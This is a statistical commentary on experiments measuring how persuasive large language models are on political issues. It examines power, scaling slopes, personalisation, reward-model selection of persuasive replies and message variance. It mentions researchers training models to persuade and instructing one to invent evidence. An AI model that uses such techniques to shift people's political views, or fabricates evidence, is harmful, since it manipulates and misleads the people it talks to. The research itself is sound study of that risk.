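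With about 10,000 conversations per prompt, the study could detect differences of around 0.65 percentage points. The table shows how much more persuasive each strategy was than the plain prompt. Norms prompts stress that other people agree, and moral reframing appeals to the person's own values. Deep canvassing starts by drawing out the person's views, and the mixed prompt lets the model choose among the strategies.

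| Prompt | Study 1, first conversation | Study 1, second conversation | Study 2 | Study 3 | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 1.41 | 2.65 | 2.05 | 2.81 | 2.29 |
| Mixed | 1.29 | 0.86 | 1.73 | 1.87 | 1.37 |
| Debate | 1.97 | 1.11 | 0.72 | 1.16 | 1.26 |
| Norms | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.32 | −0.91 | 0.04 |
| Storytelling | −0.64 | 0.75 | 0.32 | −0.80 | −0.02 |
| Moral reframing | −0.53 | −0.25 | −0.77 | −1.82 | −0.78 |
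| Deep canvassing | −1.51 | −0.68 | −0.69 | −3.47 | −1.53 |
| Typical standard error | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.23 |

The information prompt raised the persuasive effect by 27%, from 8.34 to 10.60 pp. Its lead of 0.9 pp over the mixed prompt is about four standard errors, which is enough to rank it first in the pooled data. The 0.1 pp difference between the mixed and debate prompts is too small to show which came second. In the first conversations of study 1, the debate prompt had the highest estimate, even though each prompt had about 2,700 people. Stopping there might well have led researchers to recommend the wrong strategy.

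The pooled column weights each estimate by its precision, which works well when the studies measure roughly the same effect. That seems fair for the information prompt, whose four estimates vary about as much as chance would produce. The deep canvassing estimates vary more than that, from −0.68 to −3.47 pp, a gap of more than four standard errors. Their pooled standard error of 0.23 applies to the average over these particular models and issues, and would be a poor guide to how deep canvassing would do with a new model.

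It is harder to establish whether a prompt helps some models more than others. In study 3, GPT-4.5 gained 3.15 pp more from the information prompt than the August version of GPT-4o did (interval 1.35 to 4.94). The March version of GPT-4o gained 1.71 pp more than the August version (interval −0.04 to 3.47). The researchers describe both differences as significant in their methods section, but their table gives p = 0.056 for the second.

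The standard error of that second estimate is 0.90, three times the 0.30 for the overall difference between the two GPT-4o versions. It is more than double because only one conversation in eight used the information prompt, and these small groups account for most of the uncertainty. The minimum detectable interaction was about 2.5 pp, larger than the average effect of the information prompt.

The non-significant result for invented evidence is more useful. Llama 405B was 0.73 pp less persuasive when told to invent evidence than with the ordinary information prompt (p = 0.16). The interval runs from −1.74 to 0.28 pp, so the instruction could have made the model somewhat less persuasive, but it probably increased persuasiveness very little, if at all.

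### Personalisation needed tens of thousands of conversations

Personalisation made the models 0.43 pp more persuasive on average. At *s* = 16, an experiment needs about 21,700 people per arm to detect an effect that small with 80% power. With 500 per arm, its power would be about 7%.

This may partly explain why, among the earlier studies of AI personalisation that Hackenburg and colleagues cite, some found large effects and others found little or nothing. If the true effects were all close to 0.4 pp, most studies of ordinary size would find no significant effect, and the occasional significant result would greatly overstate it. The studies also personalised messages in different ways, which may also account for some of the disagreement.

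The average combines 11 estimates from different studies, kinds of model and training methods. They range from −0.20 to 0.94 pp, and four are significant. The estimates vary no more than they would by chance if the true effect were 0.43 pp in every case, so the data don't show that any one method is better. For example, they don't show that personalisation works with reward modelling but not with fine-tuning.

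The paper also states that the effect of personalisation never exceeded 1 pp for any method or study. That is true of the estimates, but several intervals extend further. For Llama models with both fine-tuning and reward modelling, the interval runs from 0.06 to 1.81 pp. The study measured the average effect of personalisation very precisely, but it could not determine whether the most elaborate form adds almost nothing or nearly 2 pp.

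### Training models to persuade

The researchers tried two ways of making models more persuasive. The first was supervised fine-tuning, which trained a model to imitate 9,270 successful conversations from study 1. They predicted each person's final attitude from their initial attitude and other characteristics, then chose the quarter of conversations in which people had moved furthest beyond the prediction.

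The second used a reward model, a version of GPT-4o trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how persuasive a conversation would be. At each turn, the persuading model wrote 12 possible replies in study 2 and 20 in study 3, and the participant saw the one with the highest predicted score.

Fine-tuning added only 0.26 pp (p = 0.23) to the Llama models' persuasive effect. This null result is fairly informative because the upper end of the interval, 0.69 pp, is less than a tenth of those models' baseline effect of 7.3 pp. One possible reason for the small gain is that one participant's response is a poor measure of how persuasive a conversation was. Suppose the true persuasiveness of conversations has a standard deviation of 3 points, and responses vary for other reasons with a standard deviation of 17 points. The quarter of conversations with the largest responses would then be only about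 0.7 pp more persuasive than average, because most of them would rank that high due to an easily persuaded participant.

Reward modelling increased the Llama models' persuasive effect by 2.32 pp, almost four times the minimum detectable difference. The researchers found no sign that combining it with fine-tuning changed this increase, but the interval for that interaction runs from −1.11 to 0.60 pp, so it does not rule out a change in either direction.

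The next table gives the results by model, leaving out the fine-tuned versions. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Study | Model | People without / with reward modelling | Effect without | Effect with | Change | Minimum detectable change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Llama 3.1 8B | 1,635 / 1,593 | 5.93 (0.43) | 8.97 (0.46) | +3.04 | 1.5 pp |
| 2 | Llama 3.1 405B | 3,246 / 3,286 | 7.64 (0.36) | 9.76 (0.37) | +2.12 | 1.1 pp |
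| 2 | GPT-3.5 | 668 / 680 | 8.38 (0.62) | 8.09 (0.67) | −0.29 | 2.4 pp |
| 2 | GPT-4o (August) | 691 / 655 | 8.55 (0.63) | 8.40 (0.66) | −0.15 | 2.4 pp |
| 2 | GPT-4.5 | 689 / 669 | 11.44 (0.69) | 11.50 (0.64) | +0.06 | 2.4 pp |
| 3 | GPT-4o (August) | 2,611 / 2,660 | 8.62 (0.41) | 8.89 (0.40) | +0.27 | 1.2 pp |
| 3 | GPT-4o (March) | 2,686 / 2,662 | 11.76 (0.43) | 12.74 (0.43) | +0.98 | 1.2 pp |
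| 3 | GPT-4.5 | 2,625 / 2,622 | 10.51 (0.43) | 11.78 (0.44) | +1.27 | 1.2 pp |
| 3 | Grok-3 | 974 / 994 | 9.05 (0.58) | 9.66 (0.60) | +0.61 | 2.0 pp |

The increase for Llama 8B, from 5.93 to 8.97 pp, is the 51% gain mentioned in the previous section. The interval for that percentage is about 31% to 75%, which reflects uncertainty in both the increase and the baseline.

Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that reward modelling made this small model at least as persuasive as the August version of GPT-4o. The estimates are 8.97 pp for the small model and 8.55 pp for GPT-4o, but the interval for the difference runs from about −1 to 1.8 pp. The small model clearly closed most of the gap, though it could still be about 1 pp less persuasive.

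For the models that developers had already post-trained, the results of studies 2 and 3 are compatible with a single underlying effect of reward modelling. Reward modelling changed persuasiveness by −0.08 pp in study 2 and by +0.80 pp in study 3, and only the second result is significant. But the difference between them, 0.88 pp, has a standard error of √(0.49² + 0.24²), or 0.55, which gives p = 0.11 and an interval from about −0.2 to 1.9 pp. If the true effect was 0.80 pp in both studies, study 2 had only a 37% chance of detecting it.

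The results of studies 2 and 3 could also reflect a real difference between the studies, since study 3 gave the reward model more candidates to choose from and tested partly different models. GPT-4.5 was in both studies and gained 0.06 pp in study 2 and 1.27 pp in study 3, but study 2 had fewer than 700 people per arm, so this comparison can't show whether the difference is real either. The researchers' pooled estimate is 0.63 pp (p = 0.003), and about four fifths of its weight comes from study 3.

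There is much stronger evidence that reward modelling helps the Llama models more than the developers' models. In study 2, which randomly assigned people to both kinds of model, the difference in benefit is 2.4 pp, with a standard error of about 0.54 pp. The researchers suggest that the developers' models write more uniform replies, which gives the reward model less variety to choose from.

### Participants who left early

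Larger samples don't remove the bias that can arise when more people drop out of one arm than another. In study 1, 10.6% of people assigned to the smallest Qwen model left without giving a final answer, compared with 3.1% of the control group. In study 3, the figures were 3.8% for GPT-4.5 and 3.0% for the March version of GPT-4o. If the extra 0.8% would have ended up 20 points lower than those who stayed, their absence would make GPT-4.5 look about 0.16 pp more persuasive than it is.

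The researchers checked this by assuming that everyone who left had kept their initial attitude. The personalisation effect then falls from 0.43 to 0.41 pp, and GPT-4o's lead over GPT-4.5 rises from 1.25 to 1.34 pp. These changes are small, but the check depends on an assumption about people whose final attitudes nobody measured. A bias of 0.1 or 0.2 pp would hardly matter in a study with 500 people per arm, but it matters more when the whole effect is 0.43 pp.

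### Responses and people

The methods section of the researchers' manuscript reports 42,357 unique individuals, identified by their Prolific accounts. The abstract of the version published in *Science*, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, gives 76,977 participants, and the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) gives nearly 77,000. The larger number is the sum of participants across the three studies, so anyone who took part in all three is counted three times.

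If nobody completed the same study twice, at least 17,310 people (about 41%) took part in more than one. The total also leaves out 28,549 responses from the second conversations in study 1. Including them brings it to 105,526 final attitudes, or about 2.5 per person.

Repeated responses can make a sample less informative than it looks. Some people consistently end up higher than their initial answers predict, so their second response partly repeats the information in the first. Suppose each person gives *m* responses, all in the same arm, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between two responses from the same person after adjustment. The variance of the estimate is then larger than it would be with the same number of responses from different people, by a factor called the design effect:

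design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

The standard error grows by the square root of this factor. With 76,977 responses from 42,357 people, *m* averages 1.82. If ρ is 0.2, the design effect is about 1.16, the standard error is 8% larger, and the sample is equivalent to about 66,000 independent responses. If ρ is 0.5, it is equivalent to about 55,000. If ρ is 1, further responses from the same person add no information, and the sample is equivalent to 42,357. Using the average *m* slightly understates the design effect, because people who took part more often supply more of the responses.

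For most comparisons in this study, however, the design effect is close to 1. Each person appears only once in study 3, so the contrast between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 needs no correction. Pooled estimates do include some people more than once, but software assigned them to conditions afresh in each study. If Anna always ends up 5 points higher than predicted, she raises the estimated effect of personalisation when she is in the personalised arm and lowers it when she is in the other arm. She is equally likely to be in either arm each time, so her repeated responses don't add up in one direction. Fresh assignment would not, however, cancel out any tendency for some people to respond unusually strongly to personalisation itself every time.

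The confidence interval for the personalisation effect excludes zero even under very pessimistic assumptions. If each person's responses (2.5 on average) had all been in the same arm and perfectly correlated, the standard error would rise from 0.11 to about 0.17 pp, and the interval would run from 0.10 to 0.76 pp.

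## Testing whether larger models persuade more

Larger models persuade more, at least when researchers give models of different sizes the same post-training. The evidence comes from scaling slopes, which estimate how much the persuasive effect changes for a given multiple of model size or training compute. Because a slope draws on every model in an experiment, it can be precise even when most neighbouring models are too similar in persuasiveness to tell apart. However, estimating a slope requires assumptions that a direct comparison of two models doesn't need.

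### Why neighbouring models can look alike on a clear slope

The first conversational study by Hackenburg and colleagues included seven Qwen models that the researchers had tuned for conversation in the same way. The table compares each model with the next size up. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations in a model's initial training. The intervals assume the residual standard deviation of 16 points from the previous section.

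| Step up in size | Increase in compute | Change in persuasive effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B to 1.8B | 3.6 times | +0.4 pp | −1.3 to 2.1 |
| 1.8B to 4B | 2.2 times | +1.4 pp | −0.3 to 3.0 |
| 4B to 7B | 2.9 times | +2.4 pp | 0.9 to 3.8 |
| 7B to 14B | 2.0 times | −0.5 pp | −1.9 to 0.8 |
| 14B to 32B | 2.3 times | +2.5 pp | 1.1 to 3.8 |
| 32B to 72B | 1.7 times | −1.1 pp | −2.4 to 0.2 |

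Only two of the six steps are statistically significant, and two go the wrong way. But a straight line through all seven estimates, plotted against the logarithm of compute, rises by about 2.7 pp for every tenfold increase. If sampling error is the only source of uncertainty, the slope's standard error is

standard error = *s* / (√*N* × *d*)

where *N* is the total number of people and *d* is the standard deviation of log compute across them. With 6,640 people and *d* = 0.71, the standard error is 0.28 pp.

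Compute doubles between the 7B and 14B models. The fitted line predicts that a doubling adds 0.8 percentage points, with an interval of about 0.65 to 1.0. This interval is one eighth as wide as the one from comparing the two models directly, because the line uses every participant's answers and includes models that are far apart in size.

That precision assumes that the models differ from the line only by sampling error. The seven estimates lie further from it than sampling error would explain (p ≈ 0.03), so individual models seem to be somewhat more or less persuasive than their size predicts. Allowing for this raises the standard error to about 0.45 pp. Testing more models would average out this variation, but recruiting more people for the same seven would not reduce it.

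The slope also depends on how researchers measure size. Qwen 1.5 32B and Llama 3.1 8B were trained with nearly the same compute, because Meta trained its smaller model on almost four times as much text. Yet the Qwen model was 2.1 pp more persuasive (interval 0.8 to 3.4). This doesn't prove that parameters matter more than training text, since the models come from different companies. But measuring size by parameters can lead to a different conclusion than measuring it by compute. Outsiders don't know the parameter count or training compute of many commercial models.

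The last assumption is that the models had comparable post-training. If companies put more work into post-training their largest models, the slope of a line fitted to persuasiveness against size will include some of the benefit of that work.

### The 24-model experiment

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, tested whether larger models write more persuasive messages. In April and May 2024, 25,982 US adults gave their opinion on one of ten policies, most of them after reading a message of 150 to 250 words. The researchers trained 22 open models, with between 70 million and 72 billion parameters, to follow instructions using the same 10,000 examples. They also included two commercial models, GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. Each model wrote three messages per policy.

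Software gave each person a 75% chance of reading an AI message, a 5% chance of reading a human-written message, and a 20% chance of joining the control group, which read nothing. It then divided the AI readers equally among four size groups, and equally among the models within each group. Multiplying these probabilities together, and then by the total number of participants, gives the approximate number of readers for each model.

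| Size group | Models | People per model | Minimum detectable difference within the group | Minimum detectable difference from Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7B | 14 | 350 | 5.7 pp | 4.3 pp |
| 9B to 40B | 6 | 810 | 3.8 pp | 3.1 pp |
| 69B to 72B | 2 | 2,400 | 2.2 pp | 2.2 pp |
| GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus | 2 | 2,400 | 2.2 pp | 2.2 pp |

The preprint *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024) reports that eight people, or 2.17% of those assigned to the smallest model, dropped out after assignment. That arm therefore had about 370 people, which supports the first row.

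The detectable differences assume a residual standard deviation of 27 points, far more than the 16 in the conversational studies. The researchers didn't ask for people's attitudes before the message, so they could adjust only for party, ideology and political knowledge. Their published fit statistics, AIC and BIC, provide a check on the 27. Both score how well a curve fits, with a penalty for each parameter: 2 for AIC and the natural logarithm of the sample size for BIC. For the researchers' three-parameter curve, the two scores differ by 23.63, which implies about 19,500 people, almost exactly the expected number of AI readers. With that sample size, the AIC implies that raw attitudes varied around the curve with a standard deviation of about 30 points. If party, ideology and knowledge explain a fifth of the variance, the residual standard deviation is about 27.

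The persuasive effect rose by 1.26 pp (interval 0.65 to 1.87) for each one-unit increase in the natural logarithm of the parameter count, which is a 2.72-fold increase in size. Doubling the size adds 0.9 pp. A tenfold increase adds 2.9 pp (interval 1.5 to 4.3), about half the 5.77 pp effect of a model of average size in the sample.

Sampling error in people's answers alone would give this slope a standard error of about 0.1, but the published interval implies 0.31. Most of the extra uncertainty arises because the slope varies between issues. The preprint shows a shallow slope for affirmative action and a much steeper one for privatising veterans' healthcare, and the estimated standard deviation across issues is 0.87. With ten issues, this variation contributes a standard error of 0.87/√10, or 0.28, to the average slope. Doubling the number of participants would therefore hardly have narrowed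 the interval.

### What "diminishing returns" means here

The title of the 24-model study refers to diminishing returns, but any upward line on a logarithmic scale of model size implies diminishing returns per added parameter. If each doubling adds 0.9 pp, going from 7 to 14 billion parameters helps as much as going from 150 to 300 billion, so each extra billion adds less than the one before. A more informative question is whether the gain from each doubling shrinks as models grow.

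The evidence on whether persuasiveness levels off as models get larger is mixed. When Hackenburg and colleagues added quadratic and cubic terms to let the line bend, neither was significant. In an exploratory comparison of several curves, a log-logistic curve, which levels off at the top, had the best AIC. But when they left out one model at a time and predicted its persuasiveness from the others, the average errors were similar: 1.40 for the log-logistic curve, 1.47 for the straight line and 1.51 for a power law.

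Those small differences lead to very different forecasts. For a model a hundred times larger than one with 300 billion parameters, the log-logistic curve predicts a gain of 1.25 pp, while the power law predicts perhaps as much as 5 pp. The AIC favours the log-logistic curve by 11 points, which common rules of thumb treat as substantial. But this calculation probably overstates the evidence, because it treats all 19,500 answers as independent even though answers from people who read the same message all depend on that message's strengths and weaknesses.

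The top of the curve also depends on GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, whose sizes are unknown. The researchers assumed 300 billion parameters for each but mentioned unconfirmed reports of around 1.7 trillion. The slope remained similar when they assumed sizes up to and beyond a trillion. Assuming 1.7 trillion strengthened the case that the curve levels off, because the same persuasive effects were then spread over a wider range of sizes.

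These were also the only two models with their developers' own post-training. A pilot study with 2,325 people found no significant difference between Llama 2 7B as tuned by Meta and three versions tuned by the researchers. This is only weak evidence that the developers' post-training didn't affect persuasiveness, because the pilot's minimum detectable difference would have been about 4.4 pp even if everyone had been in those four arms, with nobody in a control group.

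### How much of the slope comes from failing at the task

Some of the smallest models wrote messages that were incoherent or off topic. The researchers scored every message from 0 to 3, giving one point each if it was legible, addressed the right issue and argued for the right side. Models averaging 2 or less were not persuasive at all, and both commercial models scored 3. When the researchers adjusted for this score, the slope moved towards zero and was no longer statistically significant.

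This suggests that part of the slope reflects the difference between models that can write a relevant argument and models that can't. If so, extending the slope to larger models would be a mistake, because they already do this perfectly. The preprint concluded that size helps only to the extent that it improves task completion. The published paper calls task completion only a potential mediator and notes that it was not randomly assigned.

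The caution is justified because size and task completion rise together, which makes their effects hard to separate, and a slope that loses significance after adjustment for task completion could still be well above zero. The later conversational data suggest that task completion isn't the whole explanation. Llama 3.1 8B can write coherent arguments, but the 405B version was more persuasive by 3.5 pp in study 1 and 1.7 pp in study 2, both clearly significant differences.

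### Claude 3 Opus against a 7-billion-parameter model

To illustrate diminishing returns, the 24-model study notes that Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4-Turbo were not significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B. It describes the most advanced models as "barely more persuasive" than models a tenth of their size or smaller, which is a stronger conclusion than this comparison can support.

About 350 people read Qwen1.5-7B's messages and 2,400 read Claude's. If the residual standard deviation was 27 points, the standard error of the difference between the two models is about 1.55 percentage points, and the minimum detectable difference is 4.3 percentage points. With a standard deviation of 25 or 30 points, the minimum detectable difference is 4.0 or 4.8 percentage points, respectively. Messages from the same model also differ in persuasiveness, which adds uncertainty if the aim is to compare the models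 in general.

The study's own slope predicts a gap in the same range. If Claude 3 Opus has 300 billion parameters, the predicted gap is

1.26 × ln(300/7) ≈ 4.7 pp

The experiment could therefore usually detect a gap as large as the slope predicts, but not one much smaller. If Claude's true lead was 2 pp, the contrast had only about a 25% chance of being significant. A non-significant result means the estimate was below about 3 pp, but an estimate of 2 pp, for example, would have an interval from about −1 to 5 pp, which includes both no difference and the full predicted gap.

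Qwen1.5-7B was also one of five models with 6 or 7 billion parameters. If all five were truly less persuasive than Claude by as much as the slope predicts, and each comparison with Claude had 80 to 85% power, at least one of the differences would probably not have been significant. Singling out that model after seeing the results makes small models in general look closer to Claude than they are.

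The paper's other example, Llama-2-13B, is better evidence. Its arm was more than twice as large, so the minimum detectable difference was 3.1 pp, smaller than the 4.0 pp gap the slope predicts. This model quite likely did better than its size would suggest. The researchers estimate that models typically lie about 1 pp above or below the line, so a few good mid-sized models are compatible with a real slope. The preregistered estimate is that a tenfold increase in size adds 2.9 pp, and these models don't show that the true effect is close to zero.

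### Slopes in conversations

The later conversational studies measured model size by training compute. Hackenburg and colleagues' compute figures for the open models equal six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. The slopes below show the change in persuasive effect for each tenfold increase in compute.

| Models | Number | Largest compute relative to smallest | Slope | 95% interval |
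|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 17 | 64,000 times | 1.59 pp | 1.07 to 2.13 |
| Uniformly tuned by the researchers | 10 | 5,300 times | 1.83 pp | 1.42 to 2.25 |
| Post-trained by their developers | 7 | 360 times | 0.32 pp | −1.18 to 1.85 |

These slopes aren't directly comparable with the 2.9 pp from the 24-model study, because that figure is for a tenfold increase in parameters, not compute. If developers enlarge the training text in step with the model, ten times the parameters means a hundred times the compute, and a slope of 1.59 pp gives 3.2 pp. If the amount of text stays the same, compute rises only tenfold, and the same slope gives 1.6 pp. Persuasiveness might also scale differently in written messages than in conversations, so the two studies' results don't clearly conflict.

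The slope for uniformly tuned models is the best estimate of the effect of size, because the researchers controlled the post-training. It's less certain that the relationship is a straight line. A flexible curve predicted left-out results for these models better than the line did, by 2.48 (standard error 1.33) on the researchers' measure of fit. They kept the line because the improvement wasn't significant, but with only 12 estimates, this test could easily have missed a real curve.

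The slope for the developers' models is much less certain because there are only seven of them, they cover a narrower range of compute, and their post-training varies. The two versions of GPT-4o have the same estimated compute but differ by 3.15 pp, about as much as the overall slope predicts for a hundredfold increase in compute. Some of the compute figures are also rough. The researchers based the GPT-4.5 figure on comments from industry insiders that it used about ten times as much compute as GPT-4.

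The slope is significant for uniformly tuned models and not for developers' models, but that doesn't show that the two slopes differ. The interval for developers' models includes 1.83 pp, the slope for uniformly tuned models. Hackenburg and colleagues were right to test the difference directly, by fitting one model to all the data. They estimated that the slope for developers' models was 1.39 pp lower, with an interval from −2.72 to −0.11.

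That is evidence of a difference, but not strong evidence. If we treat the two separate slopes as independent, the difference between them is −1.51 pp with a standard error of 0.79 (p of about 0.055). The combined model is more precise partly because it uses both groups to estimate how the three studies differed. The separate slopes were also not preregistered, unlike the overall slope.

Even if the difference is real, it doesn't show that making a commercial model larger has little effect. The larger models in this group may have had post-training that did less to make them persuasive. The developers' models are also near the top of the compute range, so the same pattern could appear if persuasiveness levels off at high compute for every kind of model. Separating these explanations would require very large models with identical post-training, which only the developers could easily provide.

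The choice of slope also affects the comparison between size and post-training. Hackenburg and colleagues say that the gain between the two GPT-4o versions, which they put at 3.50 pp, is larger than they would expect from using ten times (1.59 pp) or even a hundred times (3.19 pp) more compute than today's best models used. This claim is well supported for a tenfold increase but not for a hundredfold one, because the better estimate of the GPT-4o gain is 3.15 pp and the interval for a hundredfold increase is roughly 2.1 to 4.3 pp.

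### Anthropic's 2024 report and later evidence

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, made an earlier claim about scaling in *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (April 2024). The study had 3,832 participants and covered 56 claims on subjects where few people have firm views, such as ethical rules for space exploration. Participants rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read an argument of about 250 words and rated their support again. Five Claude models wrote arguments using four prompts, and three people read each argument, so each model had about 670 ratings.

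Anthropic reported a "clear scaling trend across model generations" within two classes of model. Among the smaller, cheaper models, Claude 3 Haiku beat Claude Instant 1.2. Among the larger ones, Claude 3 Opus beat Claude 2, which beat Claude 1.3. If all five were equally persuasive, chance would produce this order one time in twelve, so the order by itself is only weak evidence of a trend.

The chart also makes the differences look more certain than they are, because its error bars extend one standard error either way, about half the width of a 95% interval. Two such bars of equal length can just miss overlapping when the p-value for the difference is about 0.16. Anthropic did run pairwise tests corrected for multiple comparisons, which are a better guide than the bars. If people's changes had a standard deviation of one point on the seven-point scale, the minimum detectable difference between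 two models was roughly 0.15 points before correcting for multiple comparisons, or 2.5 points on a 0–100 scale.

Even a precisely measured trend across model generations would not isolate the effect of size, because a new generation can have more parameters, more training text and different post-training. Anthropic also gave no sizes for its models. Later work supports the idea that larger models tend to be more persuasive, and the strongest evidence comes from models that had the same post-training. But a newer or larger model is not always more persuasive than the last. GPT-4.5 was less persuasive than the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, though it was thought to be considerably larger and came out only a month earlier.

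Studies published since then have added little evidence about size. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, from December 2025, found no significant effect of which model a study used, but it had only 12 estimates from seven studies. In 2026, Dalmiere and colleagues varied the training of a single 8-billion-parameter model and relied on the earlier conversational experiments for their discussion of size. Chen and colleagues compared commercial models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, whose developers haven't published their sizes. The newest models used to estimate the slopes above date from spring 2025, so applying those slopes to the much more capable models of late 2026 is extrapolation.

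## Why more participants cannot replace more messages and issues

A claim that model A is more persuasive than model B covers messages that neither model has written yet and, usually, issues that nobody has tested. Suppose each model writes one message about prison reform and 100,000 people read each message. Model A's message moves attitudes 3 pp more than model B's, with a standard error of about 0.1 pp. A's message is clearly better, but this result gives little reason to expect A's next message to beat B's. In the 24-model study, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the true effects of messages by the same model on the same issue have a standard deviation of 3.42 pp. Two such messages would differ by nearly 4 pp on average, so a 3 pp gap could easily arise between two messages from one model.

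This spread is called message variance, and it makes the messages in an experiment a sample, just as the participants are. In the 24-model study, Hackenburg and colleagues sampled messages using settings that left some randomness in the models' choice of words, so repeating a request would have produced a different message. Each model contributed 30 messages, three on each of the ten issues.

### Clark's argument about language materials

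Herbert Clark's *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy* (1973) made this point about research on language. Imagine an experiment that times how quickly people recognise 20 nouns and 20 verbs. If the analysis accounts only for differences between people, a significant advantage for verbs suggests that new participants would also recognise these 20 verbs faster than these 20 nouns. It doesn't show that people recognise verbs faster in general, because these verbs might happen to be short or familiar. Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013) summarise the argument in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*: words and sentences have idiosyncrasies just as participants do, and the analysis has to account for both.

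Statisticians express this as a choice between fixed and random effects. Treating the words as fixed assumes that another run of the experiment would use the same ones, while treating them as random assumes that it would draw new ones from the same population. The fallacy is to treat the words as fixed and then draw a conclusion about language in general.

Clark's paper changed how psychologists analyse experiments on language. For a long time, they usually ran one test on averages for each person and another on averages for each word, and trusted a result if both were significant. Barr and colleagues found that this still produces too many false positives when effects vary a lot between people and between words. Many researchers now use mixed-effects models, which handle both kinds of variation in one analysis. The 24-model study estimated its scaling slope in a similar way, with random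 effects for messages, models and issues.

### The variance of a contrast between two models

Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2016), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, give formulas for many designs in which both people and materials are samples. In the design that matters here, each message comes from one model and each person reads one message. For a contrast between two models, the formula becomes

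variance = 2*s*²/*n* + 2τ²/*k*

where *n* and *s* mean the same as before, *k* is the number of messages per model and τ (tau) is the standard deviation of the messages' true effects. The standard error is the square root of this variance. The first term is the one from earlier sections, and it shrinks as more people take part. The second term shrinks only if the models write more messages.

With τ = 3.42 and *k* = 30, the second term alone gives a standard error of √(2 × 3.42²/30), or about 0.9 pp. Multiplying by 2.8 gives a minimum detectable difference of about 2.5 pp, even with unlimited participants. Lowering it to 1 pp would take 2 × (2.8 × 3.42)², or about 180 messages per model.

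The next table shows the minimum detectable difference for various numbers of participants, using the residual standard deviation of 27 points estimated earlier for the 24-model study. The second column leaves out message variance, as earlier sections did.

| People per model | Ignoring message variance | With 30 messages per model | With 180 messages per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 | 5.7 pp | 6.2 pp | 5.8 pp |
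| 2,400 | 2.2 pp | 3.3 pp | 2.4 pp |
| 10,000 | 1.1 pp | 2.7 pp | 1.5 pp |
| 100,000 | 0.3 pp | 2.5 pp | 1.1 pp |
| Unlimited | 0 pp | 2.5 pp | 1.0 pp |

Message variance hardly matters for the smallest models because they have only about 350 readers each. For the largest models, which have about 2,400 readers each, it raises the minimum detectable difference by half. Beyond about 10,000 readers per model, recruiting more people barely lowers that difference unless the models also write more messages.

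Westfall, Kenny and Judd (2014), in *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments*, showed that when every participant responds to the same set of stimuli, power also levels off below 100% as the number of participants grows. The maximum can be low if there are few stimuli or they vary a lot. For example, suppose the true difference is half a standard deviation, which is large for this field. With eight stimuli split between two conditions, and stimuli accounting for 30% of the variance, the formula from Judd and colleagues gives a maximum power of about 20%.

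Ignoring message variance also produces false positives, and recruiting more people makes this worse. If two models are equally persuasive on average across everything they might write, their 30 messages will still differ slightly by luck, and an experiment with enough readers will detect that difference. With 2,400 readers per model, a test that ignores message variance would be significant about 19% of the time instead of 5%. The rate rises to about 44% with 10,000 readers per model and about 79% with 100,000. Simulations of language experiments in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (Forster and Dickinson, 1976) produced false positive rates at least ten times the intended rate in extreme cases.

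### Models differ less than their messages do

The 24-model study also estimated the standard deviation between models after accounting for their size. It was 0.98 pp, less than a third of the standard deviation for messages, but this estimate is very uncertain, with an interval from 0.11 to 1.77 pp. With a standard deviation of 0.98 pp, two models of the same size would differ by about 1.1 pp on average, and only about 7% of pairs would differ by 2.5 pp or more. An experiment with 30 messages per model would miss most real differences between models of equal size, however many people took part.

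Variation between models is what researchers are trying to measure when they compare two named models. It becomes a source of error when the claim is about a kind of model, such as larger models or open models, because the models tested are then also a sample.

The comparison with human writers used even fewer messages. Hackenburg and colleagues had one human-written message for each of ten issues. They chose messages that an earlier study had found persuasive, so these were not a random selection of what people write. No model was significantly more persuasive than the human messages. If human messages vary as much as the models' messages do, the minimum detectable difference was about 4.4 pp for Claude 3 Opus with the study's readers, and would still be about 3.5 pp with unlimited readers. The result is therefore weak evidence that the best models and human writers are equally persuasive.

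### How far to trust the estimate of 3.42

Incoherent messages from tiny models may have inflated the message standard deviation. Suppose half of a tiny model's messages are off topic and have no effect, while the other half raise support by 6 pp. That mixture alone would produce a standard deviation of 3 pp. A current model would rarely write an off-topic message, so the effects of its messages might vary less. If the standard deviation were 2.5 pp, the limit with 30 messages would be about 1.8 pp, and about 100 messages per model would lower it to 1 pp.

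The inflation is probably modest, though. Models with up to 7 billion parameters wrote 420 of the 720 messages, but only about 12 people read each one, compared with about 80 for each message from the largest models. With so few readers, those 420 messages provide little information about how much true effects vary, by a rough calculation about a sixth of the information behind the 3.42. Hackenburg and colleagues also repeated their main analysis without the smallest model, and the slope held up, but that did not test the message variance.

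Sampling error alone gives the 3.42 pp estimate an interval of 2.86 to 3.98 pp, so the smallest difference detectable with 30 messages is between 2.1 and 2.9 pp. These figures come from single messages written by models available in early 2024, so a new study would do better to estimate message variance in a pilot than to reuse this estimate.

### Shared issues mostly cancel out

Some issues are easier to persuade people on than others. In the 24-model study, the persuasive effect of an average-sized model had a standard deviation of 2.32 pp across issues. This variation is the main reason the interval around the model's estimated average effect of 5.77 pp is so wide (4.07 to 7.48 pp). With ten issues, the variation contributes a standard error of 2.32/√10, or 0.73 pp, which accounts for about 70% of the variance in that estimate.

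This variation between issues cancels out in a comparison of two models if both argue about the same issues, because an easy issue raises both models' scores. If A had argued about ten issues and B about ten different ones, the random choice of issues would have added a standard error of 2.32 × √(2/10), or about 1.0 pp, which is more than the messages contribute. Judd and colleagues therefore advise using the same materials in every condition when possible. Researchers can do this with issues but not with messages, because each model writes its own.

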